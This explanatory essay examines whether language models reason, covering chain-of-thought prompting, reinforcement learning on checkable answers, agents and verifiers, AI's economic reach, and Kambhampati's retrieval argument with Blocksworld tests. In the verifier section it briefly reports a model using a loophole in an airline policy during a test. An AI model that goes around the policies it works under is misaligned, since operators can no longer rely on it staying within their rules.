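# Whether language models can reason, and what the answer implies for their economic reach

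## Language models, reasoning models and economic reach

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of a word. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and draft letters, write software and answer examination questions. In May 2026, a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Researchers still disagree about whether such models reason or only reproduce patterns from their training data. Forecasters have used both answers to predict how much office work AI will take over.

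### Predicting the next token

Given the text "The capital of France is", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "Paris" and low for nearly everything else. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, and each run requires roughly the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard.

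The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its nodes. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers or reward the outputs that people prefer.

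A language model can correctly continue "17 × 24 =" either by recalling the product, if the problem appeared often enough in its training text, or by carrying out something that amounts to multiplication. Pre-training scores both the same. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding whatever produced the text, a view that the newsletter Interconnects took up in *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025). The argument is weaker than it sounds because it concerns what very good prediction would need, and real models predict imperfectly. It therefore doesn't establish which parts of a text a given model computes and which it remembers.

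### Working before the answer

A simple change to the prompt, adding worked steps to its examples, helped language models a good deal with arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt also included a similar question about tennis balls with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the prompt included the steps of the tennis-ball solution, the model wrote its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer a chain of thought, though the name does not settle whether it is thought.

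With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, set a new record on a standard collection of school word problems. Models far below 100 billion weights gained nothing, and their steps read fluently but didn't follow from one another. In one control, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra runs of the network but added no content. Accuracy stayed about the same as without the steps, as it did when the explanation came after the answer. In the models of 2022, then, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered.

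OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of what developers now call reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out long working before they answer. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Accuracy rose with more training and when the model did more working before answering. OpenAI gave few details of the method and chose not to show users the raw working.

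Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to training on questions with checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The procedure for each question is as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and an instruction to write its working first and its answer second. It produces 16 attempts, which differ because software picks the tokens partly at random.
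2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or, for a programming problem, runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward. So does putting the working and the answer in their marked places.
3. The algorithm scores each attempt against the other 15: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
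4. The algorithm shifts the weights so that the tokens of the above-average attempts become more likely and those of the others less likely, with limits on how far one step can go.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each, and R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working grew longer during training, with more checking and more changes of approach. DeepSeek had not explicitly taught either behaviour, though the pre-training text presumably contains many examples of people checking their calculations.

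The check covers only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through faulty steps earns the same reward as a flawless derivation. The method also needs some attempts to succeed. If all 16 fail, each score equals the average, and the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the model. DeepSeek and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agree that scores went up but interpret the result differently. DeepSeek described it as reasoning that emerged from the right incentives, while Kambhampati considers it closer to retrieval from memory than to reasoning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure as a way of moving the checker's signal into the model's weights, with no guarantee that the working is correct.

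### Agents, harnesses and verifiers

A reasoning model on its own produces text, while much office work consists of changing something, such as a ledger, a booking or a customer's account. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, receive the result and continue.

Suppose a customer wants a $60 refund for a broken lamp, a task modelled on one in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The model receives the complaint, the company's refund policy and a list of tools. It writes a request to look up the customer, and software performs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and writes a request to issue the refund, and after that a confirmation email. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the software that calls the model, handles its tool requests and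 ends the loop. The harness can also impose limits, such as blocking any refund above $100. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another company's product.

A verifier is a program, a person or another model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. For the lamp, a program can check the payments database for a $60 refund instead of relying on the agent's closing message that the money is on its way. Specialists call a verifier sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and the database check is nearly sound for deciding whether the money moved. Deciding whether the policy covered the lamp, or whether the email had the right tone, takes judgment, and developers often give that job to a second model, which can be mistaken. Verifiers can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that in one flight-booking test,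 its model Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off, and the test counted this as a failure.

An unreliable agent is worth more when a verifier can check its work. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it gets three refunds in a row right is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that it gets at least one of three attempts at the same refund right is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A company with a sound verifier can achieve that 98% because it can discard failed attempts and try again. If it has no such check, or if an attempt cannot be undone, as when the money has already gone to the wrong account, its chance of getting all three refunds right remains 42%.

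### Three questions in one

People who debate whether AI "can reason" tend to treat three questions as one: whether its answers are right, what process produces them, and how far the ability extends to problems that differ from the training examples in wording, size or kind.

Even in the early data, a model could reach a right answer through faulty reasoning or a wrong one through mostly sound reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer. The steps were sound in 48, and in the other two the model had reached the right number by coincidence. They also read 50 that had ended in a wrong answer, and 46% of those were correct except for a minor mistake, such as a slip in calculation. No one could have learned from these 100 chains how the model would perform on problems ten times as long.

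Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the extra working that reasoning models write out improves their accuracy, but that it does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed without loss. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought it more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it. That is reasonable in mathematics, where others can check the proof. Mitchell worries about models that are right for the wrong reasons. This matters most where nobody can check the answer, because users then have to rely mostly on their trust in the process.

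Interconnects makes a different argument against the sceptics, that individual failures cannot prove an ability is absent, just as one bad exam cannot prove that a student never reasons. The logic is right, but it is less helpful to an employer handing over a job, who needs to know how often the ability shows up and on which cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to the end of 2025, shows uneven performance. Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

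### Economic reach

Economic reach is the share of paid work that AI can do at acceptable quality and at lower total cost than people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives the condition for a single task: AI is preferable only if its cost, including a penalty for risk, is below that of the best available person. A lower direct price is therefore not enough. In an invented example for the refund desk, a clerk costs $5 a case and makes errors in 1% of cases, and each error costs $100 to fix, so the average total is $6 a case. An AI agent costs 20 cents a case but makes errors in 7% of cases, so its average total is $7.20. The clerk is cheaper overall despite a direct price 25 times as high. The agent would become cheaper if its error rate fell below 5.8%.

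Lowering an error rate also costs money, and the last few percentage points cost the most. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) modelled this for computer vision and found that firms often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. For a firm that builds its own system, automation paid for itself on about 11% of the wages that go to tasks exposed to computer vision, and the share rises considerably when many firms split the cost of one system. The 11% figure does not apply to language models, but the rising cost of reducing errors may also make partial automation the better choice for them.

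Economic reach also depends on where the work is done. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could credibly take over a meaningful share of the labour in each of 18,797 tasks under local conditions in 124 economies. The share of tasks that qualified ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures include automation without AI and rely on the language model's judgment, but its labels did help predict which technologies firms use in countries that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical models.

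Exposure is a looser idea, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up substantially. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality. A person might therefore still spend up to half the original time on an exposed task. They estimated that about 15% of US tasks were exposed to the model alone, and 47 to 56% when added software was included. Annotators and GPT-4 made these judgments about the technology of early 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues did not predict adoption.

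Employers' and workers' actual use of AI can trail far behind exposure. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations were exposed on a version of a 2023 exposure measure, while use of its model Claude covered 33%. Legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks explain part of the gap. The gap is also partly a measurement artefact, because the 33% excludes other companies' models and gives half weight to uses in which AI assists a person.

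A firm whose costs fall won't necessarily cut jobs, because it may produce more or keep its staff for the tasks that remain. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it did find tentative evidence that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations.

Forecasters care which account of reasoning is true because they have to extrapolate from measured tasks to unmeasured ones. If models have acquired general problem-solving methods, their success should carry over to unfamiliar work with modest extra effort, and their economic reach could grow about as fast as the models improve. If they mostly retrieve and recombine what they saw in training, their reach should stay close to work that resembles the training examples or is easy to verify, and every new field would need its own data and checks.

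## What would count as reasoning

People disagree about whether language models reason partly because they mean different things by "reasoning." Researchers use at least four definitions, and a system can meet one but not another.

### Four definitions in use

The most familiar definition of reasoning is reaching a conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other. Quanta Magazine uses it, and Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, found close variants in philosophy, psychology and research on language models. Some philosophers ask for more. Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", which Millière and Buckner discuss in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), requires that a person take her premises to justify her conclusion, which excludes thoughts that merely tend to occur together.

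Other researchers look for a procedure that works reliably whatever the content. For example, Q follows from "if P, then Q" and P, whatever P and Q are about. The philosopher Nicholas Shea contrasts such procedures with associations between particular items, like the one between "Curiosity killed the" and "cat". Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

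Machine-learning researchers often treat success on multi-step problems as reasoning, regardless of the process that produced it. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers check whether a model can maintain a coherent chain of inference, combine scattered information or revise a conclusion when new evidence arrives. Sébastien Bubeck likewise prefers to discuss what models can do rather than how they do it.

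François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that also bears on the dispute about reasoning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much it practised and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, so a training method might be intelligent even if the chess program it produces has only a fixed skill. He offered the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one, and used it to design a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

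### Five test cases

Simple cases show the differences. A memorised multiplication table gives 7 × 8 = 56 but has no entry for 7 × 13, while a calculator works out both. Older chess engines, such as IBM's Deep Blue, search through possible moves and replies. A bookkeeper whose two totals differ by 54 immediately looks for two swapped digits, because swapping neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9. She learned the reason years ago and now does this from habit, though she might afterwards give an explanation that played no part in finding the error.

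The remaining case is an imaginary machine that holds a sensible hour-long conversation purely by lookup, which the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A large team first writes down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers'.

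| Case | Logical steps | Procedure for any content | Multi-step success | Efficient learning of new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication table | No | No | No, its problems are too short | No |
| Calculator | Yes | Yes, for numbers | Yes, in arithmetic | No |
| Chess engine | Mostly | Yes, within chess | Yes, in chess | No |
| Block's machine | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bookkeeper's habit | No | Only if it carries over to unfamiliar settings | Yes | Only as a sign of past learning |

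Under the logical-steps definition, the calculator reasons, because each digit it carries follows from the rules of arithmetic, but the bookkeeper does not. Boghossian's condition excludes the calculator and the chess engine, because neither takes one thing to justify another. Many philosophers find this condition too demanding because it also excludes most unconscious reasoning and probably all reasoning in animals.

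If reasoning means following a procedure that works for any content, a calculator reasons very well and most people reason poorly. The definition should also specify what the procedure is for. Block's machine finds stored conversations that begin the same way as the current one. It doesn't qualify as a reasoner, even though this rule works for every topic, because each reply is right only if the programmers happened to store a good one.

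Block's machine is an effective counterexample to definitions based on success alone. The obvious objection, which Block raised himself, is that the machine would be impossibly large. He cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller of about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense, a figure Block admitted was arbitrary, there are 10^1500 possible strings of 100 sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. He is right about definitions, but size still matters for evidence. No real system can pass a long, varied test by pure lookup, so passing one is some evidence of a better process. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some passages word for word but have a limited capacity for it, and that they demonstrably produce text absent from their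 training data. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his diagnosis and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

Under Chollet's measure, which is based on learning efficiency, the chess engine gets no credit, however well it plays. People have to learn chess, so strong play in a person is a sign of a general ability to learn. An engine may owe its play to its engineers or to more practice than any person could get. Chollet mentions OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but which ordinary players learned to beat within days of its public release. Under the same measure, someone who can no longer learn anything new but can still follow a proof would also get no credit. That person is plainly reasoning, so reasoning can't consist only of learning efficiently.

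### Names and what they assume

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) warned researchers against naming parts of a program after the abilities they hope it has. In a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, he says that a researcher who labels a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it carries out some part of understanding. "Reasoning model" and "chain of thought" are names of the same kind. A more neutral description would be a language model with extra training that writes more text before it answers, and calling this reasoning still requires an argument.

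Højer does something close to McDermott's exercise. He argues that definitions of reasoning involve logic and system, whereas language model researchers now use the word for a format, the step-by-step text that models print. He then describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that here takes a text of limited length and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training fits these probabilities to the training data, and the objective does not enforce logic. Højer concludes that apparent reasoning reflects regularities in the data, which the model reproduces approximately and with no guarantee of consistency.

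He proposes two measures of how close the approximation comes:

- Change the wording of a problem in a way that preserves its logic, and compare the model's probabilities before and after. The gap, half the sum of the absolute differences, should stay below some small number ε.
- Take a rule of logic, and check that the model gives each valid conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a model completing a syllogism about Socrates gives "mortal" a probability of 0.95, but gives it 0.85 in the same syllogism about Ana, with the remaining probability on "immortal" in both cases. The gap between the two is 0.10, and δ must be at least 0.15 to cover both error rates. For a flawless logician, the gap and the smallest possible δ would both be zero.

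Højer is right that printed steps do not establish a logical process, since Block's machine could print them too. But describing a model as a Markov kernel does not settle whether its process is logical, because a calculator is also a kernel, one that puts all its probability on the correct digit. Researchers have to measure ε and δ to tell a logical process from one that is not. Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference", which has a settled meaning in statistics, but that word carries its own assumptions. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think* that engineers call text generation "inference", and that whether it really is inference is part of what philosophers want to know.

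### Is it only statistics?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) develop the statistical objection at length in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may guess that it rained. Philosophers call this step from an effect to a possible cause abduction. A careful person then compares rival explanations, such as a sprinkler. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason this way, because they learned which words go together in human explanations and offer a plausible cause without checking it.

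Yet Floridi and colleagues also grant that a Bayesian network, a statistical model that can compute the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, effectively performs inference to the best explanation. So being statistical doesn't by itself disqualify language models. They still object that a model on its own proposes explanations but doesn't test them. This objection is more useful because someone could look for the missing step, or use tools to supply it.

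Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the general mistake of concluding that models only predict tokens because developers train them to predict tokens. Models also go through later training for other goals, and the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully explain how the system works. Natural selection shaped brains through reproduction, for example, but brains can still do algebra.

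A low-level description can still matter. Block imagined a computer that tracks every particle in a philosopher's body and so gives exactly the philosopher's replies. He judged, with some hesitation, that it would not be doing philosophy. But he also thought it crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds work differently from ours. On his view, a sceptic has to explain what is wrong with a particular process, as he did for lookup, and calling it "only statistics" doesn't do that.

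A better version of the objection is that models succeed on problems close to their training examples and fail further away. Chollet's example of such a system is a table that matches each new input to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data from any video game, it could master that game but would still fail at a new one. Whether language models work this way is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from inside the networks. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to follow chains of assignments in small programs: if x = 7, y = x and z = y, what is z? Early in training, the network relied on shallow shortcuts tied to content. It later developed a general mechanism that passes a value along the chain, whatever the variables and numbers. So this type of network can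 learn a content-independent procedure from data, at least when the task is narrow and formal. For models trained on ordinary text, Millière and Buckner cite evidence of a general mechanism for syllogisms, but the model's knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false.

They find the case for reasoning in language models weak if reasoning requires beliefs and an appreciation of reasons, and increasingly good if it requires only structured transitions that don't depend on content. Buckner's own minimum is lower still. He counts some flexible judgments of similarity as inference, such as those of lions that learned to hunt giraffes when the giraffes were stuck in a sandy riverbed. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that if models think at all, they only associate. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that reasoning models already generalise from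 examples and guess at explanations, as people constantly do.

### People as pattern matchers

Human reasoning is the standard in all these arguments, but it usually goes untested. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. A typical problem was "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", with a choice of "warmer" or "colder". The 433 problems covered positions, directions and changes of state. Half the formats involved identifying the outcome of an event, and half its cause.

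People chose correctly 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their errors depended on details that should not matter. Turning around doesn't change whether a city or a painting is to Ali's north, but people did better on distant places (64%) than on nearby objects (58%). In a follow-up with matched wording, 79% saw that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% saw this for stew. Carelessness doesn't explain these errors, because people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat theirs when the same problem came up again, and some wrote justifications for them.

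Models and people had difficulty with similar types of problem. Across problem types, the results of Google's Gemma-4-12b correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Among the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, Studdiford and Lupyan identified some that respond to the abstract relation in a problem, such as north or south, and others that respond to incidental content, such as a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly destroyed the resemblance to human answers. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models.

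The evidence about people is less direct because nobody switched off parts of their brains. Some of their apparent errors may also be reasonable readings of a story. A listener who hears about a stew and then a stove may assume that the speaker mentioned the stove for a reason. Still, the results undercut the common argument that a system isn't really reasoning if irrelevant content changes its answers, since by that standard people weren't reasoning on these tasks either. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes classify 798 as odd.

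This does not make models and people equivalent. A person who gets the painting wrong can stop, think again and see the mistake, and people use diagrams or pen and paper for formal problems. It would be fairer to compare how reliably each can switch to a content-independent procedure when a problem calls for one. On this test, the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), already outscored the participants. Their answers also resembled human answers less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect how these models work inside, so it is still unclear whether the models have more abstract procedures or better-chosen patterns.

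## Kambhampati's argument that language models retrieve and do not reason

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher in automated planning, has made the best-known case that language models succeed by recombining patterns. He set it out in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, soon after the release of GPT-4. He calls what the models do approximate retrieval. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that a database returns an exact record, while a language model reconstructs a likely completion word by word. The model therefore mixes things it has seen and can't guarantee an exact copy even of a text it has memorised. Kambhampati attributes both its creativity and its fabrications to this mixing.

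Kambhampati never denied that language models often answer correctly, but he asked whether they can do "principled reasoning". By this he means following a provably correct procedure or being able to establish from first principles that a hunch is right. He compares the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested analytical skill the first time anyone asked it, but now it mostly shows who has studied the question banks, and language models have been trained on more of these than any candidate could study.

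Put together from his papers, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

| Step in the argument | Main objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers train a language model only to fit the distribution of text, and nothing in that training would produce principled reasoning. | The training objective does not determine how a network meets it, and reasoning models also train on checkable answers. |
| 2. A model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, while planning can need a search of any length. | A model that writes intermediate tokens does more computation before it answers. |
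| 3. Success falls sharply when a test replaces familiar names with arbitrary ones and keeps the logic the same. | The fall means that a model uses the names, not that it uses nothing else, and in the best model it is now small. |
| 4. So the successes come from approximate retrieval. | A real but unreliable procedure would produce many of the same results. |

### Training on text

Kambhampati describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, traditionally by counting how often each token followed that sequence in a large collection of text. He considers the model behind the original ChatGPT to be roughly a 3,001-gram model.

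This describes the model's inputs and outputs accurately, but the model cannot make its predictions by counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^14,097 possible sequences of 3,000 tokens, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. For nearly every long prompt, the network has to extend what it learned to a text that nobody has written before. It might do so by blending similar passages, or it might have learned a rule, like the small network in the previous section that learned to pass values along chains of variables. The objective of predicting text is compatible with both.

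The premise also describes only pre-training. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* stresses that next-word prediction did not explicitly teach earlier models to reason, whereas reasoning models go through several stages of training designed to do so. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, reply that a model such as DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as its predecessors and generates every token in the same way, with only the probabilities changed. They say that training on checkable answers gradually moves part of the checker's work into the model's guesses, and they call this compiling reasoning into retrieval.

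They argue that this has to happen in stages, because a model trained on problems of one size, such as multiplications with a given number of digits, soon stops making good guesses at larger sizes. Each round of training extends the range of sizes the model can handle, which Kambhampati calls its inference horizon.

This is a plausible account of where the skill comes from, but it doesn't settle whether the weights end up holding a large stock of cases or a procedure. Practice also turns slow human reasoning into quick habit. Kambhampati and his co-authors themselves cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the work of testing ideas into the process of generating them. On that view, a system that has built its checks into how it guesses has become more intelligent.

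### A fixed amount of computation per token

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a system that takes constant time to produce its next token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They give the example of asking a model a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from given axioms in first-order logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the theorem follows, but may never end if it doesn't. Yet the model takes no longer to answer a hard question than an easy one.

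Theorists have confirmed this point and made it more exact for answers given immediately. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it emits a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier results showing that, without intermediate tokens, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. If standard conjectures hold, no choice of weights would let such a transformer determine whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets when the map can be any size.

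Merrill and Sabharwal then proved that intermediate tokens change this. They used a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one position at a time. A transformer can imitate it as follows:

1. After each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved.
2. To find the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the recorded moves.
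3. It then looks back through its own tokens for the last one written at that position, which gives the symbol now on the tape there.
4. The state and the symbol determine the machine's next step, and the transformer writes the next token.

So t tokens are enough to imitate t steps. If n is the length of the input and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens, the main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

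The middle term stands for everything that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps, and nothing that needs more than about t(n) + log n cells of tape. Different numbers of tokens therefore give very different powers:

| Intermediate tokens | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and still not one-way routes |
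| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the input |
| About n² | One-way routes as well |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on its intermediate tokens, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues, who showed that even with finite precision, a chain of thought lets a network of fixed depth solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

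Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the objection in a 2024 footnote, replying that prompting for a chain of thought, or training on worked steps, changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That reply was reasonable when people wrote the worked steps into the prompt, but it is weak against reasoning models, which write their own. In 2025 Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam pointed out that even the first ChatGPT gave responses of different lengths, some of which looked like scratch work followed by an answer. They meant to show that reasoning models are nothing new in this respect, and they denied that the length adapts to the problem. But if the length varies, the total computation per response varies too, even when the computation per token is fixed.

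The other half of the premise, that planning can need a very long search, is true of planning in general. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, note that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that such problems lie outside P. If so, no polynomial-time program can solve every planning problem, and that includes a transformer limited to polynomially many tokens. But some kinds of planning are much easier. In Blocksworld, the puzzle that Kambhampati's group uses most, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks solves any problem with n blocks in at most 4n actions. The difficulty of planning in general therefore can't explain why a model fails with five blocks.

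These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed their transformers by hand and idealised the attention mechanism, and their proofs do not guarantee that training would find such weights. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) addressed learning directly in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, asking whether a transformer trained on short plans can check whether much longer ones are valid.

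Whether transformers can learn to check plans longer than those they were trained on depends on the rules of the domain. Suppose a plan puts red balls into an empty bag and takes them out, and the checker must determine whether the bag contains red at the end. If the rules forbid adding red when it is already there and removing it when it isn't, the checker only needs to count, because red is in the bag if additions outnumber removals. Under a formal model of training, transformers can provably learn such counts from short plans and apply them to plans of any length. If the rules allow actions that change nothing, such as removing red from a bag without any, the count can be wrong, and the checker has to find the last action that affected red. In some domains of this kind, transformers should fail on longer plans. Sarrof and colleagues' experimental results matched the theory.

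Every action in Blocksworld changes every fact it lists, so Blocksworld is one of the learnable cases. The theorem covers only checking a plan, which is usually easier than finding one. Still, it contradicts the general claim that a network trained on examples can only store cases. A transformer can learn a procedure that works at any length in one domain and fail to learn one in a domain that looks very similar.

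### Blocksworld with and without its names

Kambhampati's most influential evidence came from an obfuscation test, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones but leaves its logic unchanged. He reasoned that this should make retrieval less effective, because the problem no longer resembles anything in the training text, but should not affect a system that really plans, just as it does not affect ordinary planning software.

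In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The same problem in nonsense words, invented here as an illustration, looks like this:

| | Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. Nothing is on B or C. The hand is empty. | vex(C, A), pid(A), pid(B), lom(B), lom(C), tar |
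| Goal | A is on B. | vex(A, B) |
| Step 1 | Unstack C from A. | grell(C, A) |
| Step 2 | Put C down on the table. | nim(C) |
| Step 3 | Pick up A. | fost(A) |
| Step 4 | Stack A on B. | harb(A, B) |

The prompt also gives the rule for each action. For example, grell(x, y) requires vex(x, y), lom(x) and tar. Afterwards suk(x) and lom(y) are true, and the three conditions are false.

In the plain version, most people see at once that C is in the way. In the obfuscated version, they have to work backwards from the goal, vex(A, B). Only harb produces a vex, and it requires suk(A), which means the hand is holding A, so fost(A) has to come first. But fost(A) requires lom(A), which is false until grell(C, A) makes it true. That action also makes tar, the empty hand, false, and nim(C) restores it. The order is therefore grell, nim, fost, harb, and people can work it out without knowing that the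 objects are blocks.

Kambhampati's group built PlanBench in 2022 to run such tests on a large scale. Its standard set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, each also available in an obfuscated version called Mystery Blocksworld. The results in Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, together with their later figures for DeepSeek-R1, are now history, but they show how sudden the change was:

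| Model, with no worked example in the prompt | Plain | Mystery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 42.6% |

GPT-4 solved 210 of the plain problems and only one of the obfuscated ones. The unfamiliar words might have confused it, so Valmeekam and colleagues also put the translation between the two versions into the prompt. Language models translate well, so a model that could combine translating with planning should have come close to its score on the plain problems. With the translation, GPT-4 solved 10% of the obfuscated problems. This result is better evidence for Kambhampati's argument than the original drop in score, and his conclusion was fair for the models of 2023 and early 2024.

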